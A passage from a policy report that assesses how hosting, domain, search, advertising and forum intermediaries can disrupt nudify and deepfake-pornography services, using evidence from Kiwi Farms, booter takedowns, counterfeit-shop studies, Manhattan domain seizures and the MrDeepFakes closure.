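| Company renting out graphics processors | The making of new images | Hours | The customer's account and how much computing it uses |
| Content delivery network (CDN) | Speed and protection from attacks | Minutes to hours | The traffic it relays |
| Domain registrar or registry | The web address | Minutes to hours | The name and the buyer's details |
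| Sign-in provider | One way of logging in | Hours | Which accounts log in to which site |

The times are rough estimates for an operator who has kept copies of everything and can find another willing supplier.

A host stores a site's files and customer accounts and runs its software. An operator with a recent backup can move the site to another company's server, but one without a backup may have to close the site. When the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, its operators blamed the loss of both a provider and data. Hosts can often read what is on their machines, but they seldom look unless someone complains, and customers can encrypt some of it.

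If a site loses access to its graphics processors, its pages still load, but it can't generate images until the operator sets up the model on another machine. A company that only rents out the machine doesn't normally see the images. Other companies run the model themselves and charge for each image. They receive every photo and request, so they can filter them much as xAI can with Grok.

A CDN also hides the host's address, so if it stops serving a site, people with complaints can find out which hosting company to contact. A CDN usually has to decrypt the pages it delivers, so it could in principle inspect uploaded photos, but it relays far too much traffic for its staff to look at.

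A registrar sells domain names, while a registry keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as .com. An operator may be able to move a name away from an unfriendly registrar, but can't use it anywhere if the registry suspends it. The server will still work with a new name, but old links and bookmarks will not, which matters to nudify sites because so many of their visitors come directly.

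If Google withdrew its sign-in button from a site, some customers couldn't reach their accounts or the credits they had bought. But the site would normally have their email addresses and could send them another way to log in.

### Kiwi Farms

The best evidence on what happens when several of these companies withdraw their services comes from Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members have harassed transgender people, feminists and others. Some of the people they targeted killed themselves. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies technology companies' attempt to shut down the forum, which was probably the most extensive attempt of its kind.

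Kiwi Farms had survived the loss of individual suppliers. Hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers had banned it by 2019, and a registrar dropped it in 2021 but gave it 14 days to find another. Neither made much difference. Then, in August 2022, someone on the forum falsely reported a Canadian trans activist to the police as a murderer, which brought armed officers to her home. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the site, and other companies soon became involved:

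- **3 September:** Cloudflare withdrew. The forum stayed online at a Russian address, protected by the Russian company DDoS-Guard.
- **5 September:** DDoS-Guard withdrew as well.
- **15 September:** A third protection company, DiamWall, and the provider of one of the forum's domains ended their support.
- **18 September:** All the forum's addresses were down, including the one on the dark web. It returned about nine days later.
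- **23 October:** Zayo, one of roughly 15 networks that form the backbone of the internet, blocked the forum. It was offline for another week before it found a route through other networks.

The researchers collected the forum's entire public history, about 10 million posts. They compared daily activity from July to early September with the rest of 2022, and used estimates of web traffic to follow visitors between the forum's six main addresses. Posts, active users and visits all fell by about half. Around 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members, who had written 80% of the posts.

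The publicity also attracted people to the forum. Traffic doubled the day after Cloudflare withdrew, and nearly 1,500 newcomers had posted by the end of the year. For their first two weeks, their posts scored at least twice as high as before on an automated measure of toxicity. Many members used the forum's Telegram channels while it was down, but most returned when it came back online.

Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to the owner's skill and persistence. He controlled all the forum's data, founded his own hosting company and built his own protection against attacks. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. After the study period, activity apparently returned to its earlier level at one point, though the forum moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. The researchers couldn't measure whether the forum's members harassed fewer people offline.

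Most nudify customers are probably more like the casual Kiwi Farms users who left than the core members who waited, so a week offline could seriously damage a nudify business. It might do much less to reduce the number of fake nudes, because customers can choose from many other services. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, had few close substitutes, and the researchers found no significant shift to its main rival.

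### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Booters are a closer comparison because they too sell a cheap service to unskilled customers who can easily try another website. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They recorded many of the attacks that booters typically make by using decoy computers that attackers mistook for machines they could exploit. They also collected the running attack totals that booters publish to impress customers.

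Attacks rise and fall with school holidays, and they were becoming more common over the period, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown would mislead. The researchers fitted a model of this form to the weekly counts:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + *β* × *x*

Here *x* is 1 in weeks when an intervention seems to have had an effect and 0 in other weeks. For the FBI's action in December 2018, *β* was −0.393. Since *e*^−0.393 is about 0.68, there were roughly 32% fewer attacks in those weeks than expected from the trend and season.

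*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of model to study two later waves of domain seizures and checked the results against four sets of attack data.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
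| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize the domains of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize the domains of 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

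Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction and then matched those periods to events, so some of the earlier matches could be coincidences. The figure for December 2022 may also be too high because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. If attacks fell by 30% for the full six weeks and then returned to normal, that would prevent about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

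The longest-lasting effect came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. An FBI agent had telephoned the forum's owner before the closure. Customers lost a convenient place to find a booter, though no booter had to go offline.

The 2018 seizures took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. The remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of the market, and attacks started growing again the following March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Kopp and colleagues identified 58 booter domains in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) and found that, despite the seizures, a growing number of them ranked among the million most popular websites.

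By 2022 the police were better prepared. They redirected the seized domains to a warning page, which the researchers hosted, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that told customers they were breaking the law. Of the 48 booters that lost their domains, 23 never returned, and half of the other 25 were back within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators also got newly registered domains working faster, in a median of two hours instead of eight.

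Visits to the booters that returned at new addresses after the first wave settled at 80–90% below the traffic to their seized addresses. Yet the total number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found other booters or new ones opened. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning pages visited more than one seized site, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Measuring only the traffic to returning sites would have made the takedown look like a lasting success.

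Some effects lasted longer. Several operators gave up, and one wrote that the income was too risky. On HackForums, people became less likely to describe booters as legal, or to assume that the police would ignore them. Vu and colleagues think takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, which would help explain why the second wave had so little effect.

Booters also sell attacks to one another. Webstresser's closure appears to have disrupted smaller services that relied on it. In the later data, ten booters received 97% of the automated requests that reached the seized domains. Closing a service that supplies images to other nudify sites could similarly disrupt those sites, though their operators could look for a new supplier.

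### The Manhattan seizures

Prosecutors have begun to use domain seizures against synthetic NCII. On 14 September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 domains under a court order. The office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) describes the sites as sellers of deepfake pornography depicting about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life. The case concerned the sale of finished videos, so it shows little about how a website that makes images to order would respond to a seizure.

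Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg seized 12 deepfake porn sites after a complaint from one woman whose images were on a site (Lane, 2026). Under the law used for the seizures, publishing such images is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Bragg had not charged anyone, and he acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. He called the companies that host the material a consequential place to start.

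Bragg said his office could act as long as a website was accessible from Manhattan, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). But the office still needs a registrar or registry that will obey the order. The share of seized booter domains with American registrations fell from 88% in the first wave of seizures to 69% in the second, and the police had left at least one booter alone because its domain and hosting were both abroad. A prosecutor who relies on American domain companies may therefore be able to seize fewer sites with each wave.

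*Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reported that the 12 sites were offline the next day. There appears to be no public report on whether they have since returned. Bragg named a few of them, but his office doesn't seem to have published the full list, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. The booter cases suggest that some will return unless the operators also lost their servers or fear prosecution. The office has promised to watch for new domains, and it can probably seize those more quickly now that it has built a case.

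Cole also describes an earlier federal action, in June 2026, against two domains with thousands of fake images of famous women. Neither case has yet produced traffic data like that for booters. Prosecutors could easily collect it by counting visits to the notices now on the seized domains.

### Identity checks for people who rent computing

A new domain or server is easy to get, partly because sellers ask little about the buyer. Some policymakers want cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report any who train very large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

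A nudify service would never trigger a report of that kind, because the reports cover training a model and the service only makes pictures with an existing one. This part of the proposal was based on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Making one picture takes very roughly 10^15 operations, so a service would have to make about 100 billion pictures to use as much computing.

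A nudify service's cloud computing bill would be too small to stand out. Suppose a picture takes 10 seconds on one graphics processor. A service that makes 100,000 pictures a day would need about 12 processors running constantly, which is a small order for a large cloud company. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, the computing for each picture would cost about half a cent, compared with the average price of 31 cents that nudify sites charged in 2024. The operator could pay ten times as much to a company that doesn't check how customers use its processors and still make money, though the paid pictures also have to cover the cost of the free ones.

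A nudify service's computing work looks ordinary to a cloud company, since an online clothes shop might use the same software. The company could search its customers' disks for known models, but the most common ones have many lawful uses, and customers can encrypt their files. Routine searches would also worry hospitals, law firms and other customers who expect privacy. A cloud company is much more likely to learn about a nudify service from someone who has seen the website and can connect it to the account.

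Identity checks could help at that point. A company that knows who its customer is can refuse to let that person open another account, and investigators can ask it for a name. In their booter study, Vu and colleagues mention an operator who was arrested in 2018 after an investigation into his Cloudflare account, which was linked to his Google account. Identity checks are therefore easier to justify as a way to catch operators and make it harder for them to return than as a way to detect image generation.

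Determined operators would find ways around identity checks, such as using false documents, paying someone else to open the account, renting from a reseller abroad or buying a dozen graphics cards. The Commerce Department's proposal would also have missed American operators, because it covered only foreign customers. A narrower rule might require checks only after a credible complaint, which would spare most lawful customers but give operators some time before anyone asked who they were.

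### Whether infrastructure companies should judge content

Cloudflare, which relays a large share of the world's web traffic, initially refused to drop the forum Kiwi Farms. According to the Kiwi Farms study by Vu and colleagues, the company considered the forum immoral but thought it deserved the same protection as any other customer as long as it didn't break American law. Cloudflare feared that removing sites for their content would lead to demands for more removals, and it preferred to act on court orders. It also argued that the material would only go elsewhere.

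Three days after publishing that policy, Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "immediate threat to human life". It said that the legal process was too slow to deal with the danger, and denied that it was giving in to the campaign. DDoS-Guard and DiamWall also dropped the forum, while maintaining that moderating content wasn't their job.

Vu and colleagues accept that a company can choose its customers, and say that ending a contract with Kiwi Farms didn't violate the principle of free speech. But they also worry that governments will exploit the power that activists have shown these companies hold. They argue that an official takedown in Europe should rest on a clear law and a decision by a judge or another neutral person, and that it must be effective to count as necessary.

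The same study points out that a regulator relying on court orders would have to find where a site had moved after each order and then return to court for another, so each step could take months instead of hours. A nudify operator who can move in two days would be operating for most of that time.

Cloudflare's concern about precedent is more persuasive for a forum than for a nudify site. Kiwi Farms contained millions of posts, most of which the researchers' software rated as non-toxic, and its owner publicly condemned the crimes that some members committed. A company deciding whether to keep it online had to weigh lawful speech against the danger to the people its members targeted. A site that offers to undress any woman in a photo has no comparable body of discussion to protect.

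General-purpose image editors are a harder case, and infrastructure companies can't target only their harmful uses. A registrar can't remove one feature or page without disabling the whole domain, whereas the company that runs the model can block harmful images and still allow others.

The companies that are hardest to replace may also be the most reluctant to act. In May 2023, the Greek organisation Harica said it would revoke the certificates that let browsers verify Kiwi Farms' dark-web site. Someone then pointed out that only one other organisation issued certificates of this kind. Harica postponed its decision the next day and said it would wait for the police to investigate.

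## Search engines, advertising and referral links

A nudify site that keeps its host and web address still needs people to find it. Search engines, advertising platforms and the social networks where users post links can make the site harder to find, but they cannot take it offline.

A quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites came from unpaid search results, and just over half were direct. According to ISD, links on other websites brought another 16.1%, social media 3.6% and display ads 2.7%. Even a small percentage can mean many visits. X sent 1.3 million visits to nudify tools, Reddit 691,000 and Facebook 464,000.

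Search, ads and links probably bring in a larger share of a site's new customers than of its visits, because people who first find a site that way can later return to it directly.

### What a search engine can remove

A search engine copies pages from the web into an index, then chooses and ranks entries from the index when someone types a query. It can intervene in several ways:

| Measure | What changes | What still works |
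|---|---|---|
| Delisting an image or page | That address no longer appears in the results | The rest of the site, and any copies the search engine hasn't found |
| Delisting a site | None of its pages appear, even in a search for its name | Direct visits, links and other search engines |
| Demoting a site | Its pages appear lower in the results | Often a search for its name, because few other pages match |
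| Blocking a query | Certain words bring up no results, or only harmless ones | Other words for the same thing |

Delisting material from a search engine leaves it online. Google warns people who request removal that others may still find the material through a shared link or another search engine.

Delisting an image from search results can help the person it depicts, but it has little effect on the tool that made it. A nudify site sends the image to its customer, so search engines won't index it unless someone posts it publicly.

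### How Google and Microsoft treat fake nudes

Most of what the two companies have announced concerns images. For years, Google has accepted requests to remove fake explicit images. *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* (Higham, 2024) describes the measures it added in July 2024. When Google grants a request, it also removes duplicates of the image and tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about the same person. It demotes sites that have had many such removals. Since February 2026, people have been able to report several images on one form and choose whether to turn on the filter (Wong, 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*).

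Google and Microsoft also work with StopNCII, a service run by a British charity. An adult can use it to make a hash of an intimate image without uploading the image, and participating companies look for matches. Microsoft announced a trial in Bing in 2024 (*An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse*). By May 2026 it had extended the matching to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. Google said in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* (Hunt, 2025) that it would start using the hashes within months. The service can't help someone who has no copy of the fake to hash, and each new fake needs a new hash.

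These measures seem to have made fake nudes harder to find. Higham says Google's changes in 2024 cut exposure to explicit images by over 70% on searches that sought fakes of a named person. That is Google's own figure, but there is some outside evidence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* reports that desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes in early May 2024 was 21% below its average for the previous six months, and that traffic to the second most popular site was down 25%.

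In Denmark, Digitalt Ansvar's *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* ("Less visible, still searchable", 2025) found that search engines did far less to spread such material than a year earlier. In 2024, Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo all gave high rankings to sites containing it.

### Searches for the tools

The tools themselves have remained easier to find. In an April 2025 letter to a British parliamentary committee, Microsoft (2025) said that Bing was taking steps to demote sites marketed as tools for creating deepfake pornography. But ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, with data up to July 2025, reports that Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one such tool in the first 20 results for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app". 404 Media pointed out that a tool was Bing's first result for all three terms.

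Lai (2025), in *A year on*, a report for the British organisation Internet Matters, describes a similar test in November 2025. The broadband connection had parental controls turned on. The table shows how many results on the first page, leaving out ads, were nudify sites:

| Search | Google (10 results) | Bing (10 results) | Yahoo (7 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudify AI" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "undress AI" | 9 | 2 | 2 |
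| "declothing AI" | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The search for "nudify AI" returned articles about the tools rather than the sites offering them. The test can't show whether the search engines treated that phrase specially or news coverage outranked the sites. Either way, anyone who tried a second phrase would have found plenty of the sites. App stores had the same problem when they blocked a few obvious words.

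Blocking every search that contains "nudify" would also hide news reports and advice for victims. Delisting nudify sites would be more precise and would work for any query. The 21 sites in Lai's test should have been easy to identify, since many advertised their purpose openly. But a search engine would have to keep finding new addresses, as well as overview pages like those that Offlimits found promoting the sites.

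### Experiments with search rankings

Google might demote a site because fewer people want it, so a fall in traffic after a demotion doesn't prove that the demotion caused it. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They gave each participant a $20 prepaid card and asked them to choose a film from a list of 50 and look for it with a search engine the researchers had built. Participants could pay for the film or get a pirated copy, and kept whatever money was left.

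Some participants saw a major search engine's unaltered results. For others, the researchers replaced all the pirate links on the first page with legal ones and put legal links in the top three places on each of the next nine pages. A second experiment, with college-aged participants, added a milder version that changed only the top three results on the first page.

| Share who got the film legally | Unchanged results | Mild demotion of piracy | Strong demotion of piracy |
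|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 48 of 60 (80%) | – | 67 of 71 (94%) |
| College-aged | 26 of 42 (62%) | 37 of 49 (76%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| General population, first search suggested piracy | 4 of 12 (33%) | – | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| College-aged, first search suggested piracy | 0 of 13 (0%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The ranking clearly affected what people did, whether it favored legal or pirate links. When the search results strongly promoted pirate links, only 57% of the general group and 39% of the younger group got the film legally.

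The results for people who initially looked for pirated copies come from very small groups. The experiment also measured only a single search, so it can't show whether people would have learned to get around the new rankings. The researchers' programme received unrestricted funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wanted search engines to do more about piracy, though the researchers say the association had no control over the study.

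More importantly, the film's fans could get the same film legally, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. If the first page of search results contains only news articles, that person may give up, try other search terms or ask on a forum.

*It's the Algorithm* tested demotion without offering people such a substitute. Its researchers worked with a live web search engine and collected nearly half a million observations of people whose results included misinformation sites. Demoting the sites cut engagement with them by more than half, while giving users information about the sites had no statistically significant effect. This gives reason to doubt that the warnings requested by American attorneys general would achieve much without demotion.

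The ten busiest nudify sites get a quarter of their visits from search. If demotion had the same effect on these sites, it would halve those visits and reduce their total visits by about 12.5%. The loss would be smaller if some users reached the sites by other routes.

### Casual and determined users

Demoting a site in search results makes it take longer to find, which most affects people who don't yet have a particular site in mind. They tend to choose from the first few results and may stop looking if those are no use. Demotion doesn't affect regular customers who reach the site through a bookmark.

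Fortune's *Google sends little traffic to pirate sites* (2013) reports that about one in five searches related to music piracy included the name of a pirate site, so those users already knew where they wanted to go. The pirate site isoHunt said that search engines supplied less than 25% of its traffic and that it could survive without them. But Fortune also notes that some people first find a site through a search and go straight there afterwards. Demoting pirate sites in search results could therefore reduce the number of new regular visitors, even if it hardly affected existing ones.

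In the film experiment, people whose first search suggested piracy changed their behaviour a lot when legal links replaced the pirate ones. They did try harder, making about four searches on average instead of 2.5, but most of them eventually paid. Search rankings evidently influence even people who want something illegal. Rankings probably have less influence on people who already know where to find it, and members of forums such as 4chan can learn that from each other.

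### How counterfeit shops responded

Sellers can also respond to demotion. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied shops that sold fake luxury goods and attracted customers by manipulating Google's results. A seller would set up hundreds of "doorway" pages, many on hacked websites. These pages delivered text full of relevant keywords to Google's software but showed the shop to people who clicked on the search result.

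For eight months from November 2013, the researchers collected Google results for 16 groups of products, most of them single brands. They found 2.7 million results that led through 27,000 doorways to almost 7,500 shops selling fake goods. In the five worst-affected groups, such results at times made up between 31% and 42% of the top 100. They traced more than half of the 2.7 million results to 52 campaigns.

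They estimated sales by placing test orders. If a shop numbers one order 1,000 and another a week later 1,071, it received at most 70 orders in between.

For the four campaigns examined this way, sales generally rose and fell with the number of results. One campaign lost most of its places in the top 100 in mid-December. Its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops later stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether orders slowed because Google had demoted the pages, warning labels had put customers off, or the seller had given up promoting them.

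Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but still had hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. A search engine may therefore need to push a seller's pages a long way down the rankings to reduce its orders.

Google also labelled some results as possibly hacked, but it labelled only 2.5% of the results that led to fake goods. The labels usually applied only to a site's home page, although the doorway was often on another page. For the labels the researchers could date, Google took between 13 and 32 days on average to add them.

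The brands' lawyers were even slower, typically seizing a shop's domain after it had been in the search results for about seven to ten weeks. They seized the domains of 290 of the shops, or 3.9%. The sellers redirected customers from 187 of these to new shops, in one case within 24 hours. This was easy because the doorways were still in Google's results and the sellers only had to point them to a new shop. Seizing a nudify site's domain could fail in the same way if the pages that send it customers keep their rankings and their links are changed to a new domain. Wang and colleagues recommend acting against a whole campaign at once.

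### Paid advertising

An advertising platform has more control over an ad than a search engine has over an ordinary result, because it can check the ad before anyone sees it and close the advertiser's account. Even so, 404 Media's *Google Search Includes Paid Promotion of Nudify Apps* reported in 2024 that searches such as "undress apps" brought up ads for nudify services. Google had recently banned such ads and had been trying to demote these services in its unpaid results. In April 2026, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, asked Google how many people it employed to identify nudify apps and their ads.

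Meta has had the most public trouble with these advertisers. In June 2025, it filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI. Meta said it had repeatedly removed the company's ads, but that the company had kept finding ways past its review process. It asked the court to stop the company from advertising on its platforms. It also announced new technology for detecting nudify ads that contain no nudity.

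Meta could already refuse the ads without a court order, but it struggled to recognise the advertiser each time it returned. An order against one company also does little about the others. Indicator's count of more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025 apparently includes the months before the lawsuit, so it can't be used to measure the lawsuit's effect. But the network of disguised apps that WIRED and AI Forensics exposed in November 2026 had also found customers through ads on Meta's platforms, well over a year after Meta went to court.

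Graphika found cloaking on advertised nudify domains, similar to the trick the counterfeit shops used. This helps explain why ad review misses some of these services. A platform could catch more of them by visiting the advertised page from an ordinary phone after approving the ad.

Advertisers that get past review still have to make a profit. One counterfeit Chanel shop in the study by Wang and colleagues made roughly one sale for every 151 visits. If a nudify site sold $10 bundles of credits at the same rate, each visit would bring in about 7 cents, and the site would lose money on ads that cost more than that per click unless customers bought again. The real rate for nudify sites could be quite different. But if their margins are this thin, a platform could discourage many advertisers without catching every ad, by making them replace accounts and domains more often.

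Some promotion looks like advertising but bypasses the platforms' ad systems, so a platform can delete the posts but has no advertising account to close. ISD counted almost 290,000 mentions of nudify and similar tools on X between June 2020 and July 2025, about 70% of all the mentions it found online. Suspected automated advertising caused a large spike in mid-2023. Many of these posts used the names of popular tools that had closed, to attract people still searching for them.

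### Referral links

Nudify services can avoid paying for useless clicks by rewarding promoters only when they bring in a customer. Some services give promoters a share of the revenue, while others give them credits for more images. Ding and colleagues cite a Graphika finding that the number of referral links for nudify services grew by 2,000% in a year.

*It Takes a Forum* examined 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, covering June to November 2025. The researchers read 400 of those that contained links, compiled a list of 54 commercial nudify apps, and searched the full collection for the apps' names. The search found 3,683 posts and comments, or 4.7%. The researchers checked 400 of these and found only one that didn't mention a nudify app, though the search may have missed other mentions.

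Of the 1,543 users who named an app, 1,021 (66%) also shared a referral link. This suggests that much of what looks like a personal recommendation on the forums studied comes with a reward. According to one post, users would earn two free credits when a friend bought some. Other users offered to click on a stranger's link if the stranger clicked on theirs. The study covered only forums where such links are likely to be welcome, so the 66% figure can't be applied to everyone who talks about nudify apps.

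Many people promoted the apps. The average promoter posted referral links only 2.4 times, and even the ten most active did so on fewer than 15 days each. One post about a Telegram bot attracted more than 380 replies with referral links, some of them probably from automated accounts. None of the ten most active promoters had been banned from the forums where they posted, but banning them would have removed only a small part of the traffic. Reddit could achieve more by blocking links to the apps themselves, which would require a list of only 54 names, although the operators could set up new addresses.

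Mentions of the most popular app, which *It Takes a Forum* calls Application A, dwindled after October 2025, when the company behind it changed its terms of service so that it could end any rewards programme and remove credits from users' accounts. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The study treats this as evidence that a provider can reduce promotion by changing the incentives it offers.

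The timing fits that explanation, but the study had no comparison that could rule out other explanations, and its data ended on 21 November, only weeks after the change. Some users moved to other apps. The app company also made the decision itself, and an intermediary can't change a nudify service's reward scheme. Reddit could have a similar effect by making the referral links useless, since few people would post links that never earned them credits.

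Payment companies have little control over referral rewards given as credits, because no money changes hands. But referral links have to be public to work, so investigators can also use them to find the services. The researchers suggest searching Reddit regularly for new ones, and search engines could use the resulting list to decide which sites to delist.

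## Where users and sellers go after a service is cut off

When the company behind a popular nudify app cut back its rewards in 2025, some users moved to other apps. People can also move when an intermediary cuts off a service completely. The longest record of such moves is of the makers and viewers of deepfake pornography, who lost their main meeting place in 2018 and again in 2025.

### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

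The Reddit forum r/deepfakes became widely known in December 2017. Its members put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos and taught each other how to do it. Reddit banned the forum on 7 February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers. The company changed its rules on involuntary pornography the same day, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Other popular sites had already banned such videos, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018). This left members with few large platforms to move to.

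MrDeepFakes opened eight days after Reddit banned r/deepfakes. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared posts on the MrDeepFakes forum with an archive of r/deepfakes. The forum averaged 724.5 posts a month from the start of 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018, the subreddit's busiest month.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the ban. In January 2018 the technology was new and in the news, and interest might have faded anyway. Some members also went elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list 4chan, 8chan, Voat, Telegram and Discord among the places such communities have used. Still, members thought the bans had hurt them. In August 2018, after another deepfake site had closed, one wrote that the community had lost many of its members and might not survive another blow.

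The deepfake community that Reddit banned survived on MrDeepFakes and eventually grew well beyond its original size. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found that the site had relatively little activity in its first few years but expanded rapidly from 2021. By November 2023 it hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, which had been watched more than 1.5 billion times. Google searches for deepfake pornography rose over the same period, so the growth probably had more to do with better technology and wider interest than with Reddit's ban, although a specialist site already existed to serve the new demand.

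Reddit's ban also helped make MrDeepFakes important. About half of the threads on r/deepfakes had been about technical problems, and Reddit removed these along with the pornography. Timmerman and colleagues point out that the community then had to rebuild both, and did so on the same site. Many members came to see it as their only safe option, because they expected mainstream platforms to ban any new group. Of 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes, 17 linked to the pages of two popular programs, and those pages directed people who needed help to MrDeepFakes.

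### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. A notice on the site's home page, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), attributed the closure to a "critical service provider" and a loss of data and said the site would not return. 404 Media could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). The operators may have had other reasons to stop. CBC News and Bellingcat published investigations that year linking a Canadian pharmacist to the site.

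Sellers could leave MrDeepFakes fairly easily. Only 657 accounts had uploaded more than 95% of the videos, and a quarter of the video descriptions invited viewers to contact the uploader privately, often through Telegram, Discord or email. About a third of the descriptions linked to other sites, and half of those links led to payment or subscription pages such as PayPal and Patreon. Buyers and sellers usually negotiated prices privately. The average advertised price was $87.50 per video, so a seller who kept a few dozen regular customers could continue without the site.

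Finding new customers would have been harder. More than 90% of the 707 people who publicly asked to buy a video did so only once. Sellers had also built up reviews on the site, and some had a badge showing that moderators had checked their work. They could take their customers' contact details with them, but not the reviews or badges.

Viewers had other sites to go to. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found fake sexual images of 26 members of Congress across 11 deepfake pornography sites, according to Ding and colleagues.

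### Three other sites after the closure

The most direct evidence on what happened next comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who measured activity on three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They treated the closure and the US House of Representatives' vote on the Take It Down Act as a single event because the two came too close together to separate their effects. The House had passed the Act on 28 April 2025, a week before the closure, and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including synthetic ones.

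The study withheld the names of two of the three sites. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes and deepfakes. Website B lets people upload sexual pictures and tag them, with tags including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third is 4chan, where the study used a board for adult requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Most of these requests targeted private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

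Activity on a pornography site can change for many reasons, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after 28 April could mislead. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the event. For each deepfake section, software builds a weighted average of other sections of the same site that contain ordinary pornography:

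estimated posts in week *t* = *w*₁ × (posts in section 1) + *w*₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The software sets them so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event, then keeps them fixed. For example, if the deepfake section used to get 1,000 posts a week, a mix of 60% of a section with 800 posts and 40% of one with 1,300 would match it. If those two sections later get 900 and 1,400 posts, the estimate rises to 1,100. If the deepfake section actually gets 1,600, the gap is 500 posts.

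A gap might appear by chance, so the researchers also ran placebo tests. They repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had targeted it, and measured how much larger its gaps became afterwards. If the deepfake section has the largest increase of the 27 sections, its *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the chance that a section picked at random would have the largest increase.

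| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
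| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the gap on Website A totaled about 17,000 posts, or 23% of all posts in that section during the study. The share was about 15% for the 4chan board and 5% for the "AI-generated" tag. The 4chan figure includes replies, and threads there averaged about 12 posts, so it amounts to roughly 280 extra threads a week.

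Two of the tags on Website B showed no clear change. "Fakes" posts rose slightly, but the rise was typical of the placebo results. "Celebrities" posts fell, but seven other sections had more extreme results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also tried to measure contributors for both tags but dropped the results because the weighted averages didn't fit well before the event.

### Whether the closure caused the increase

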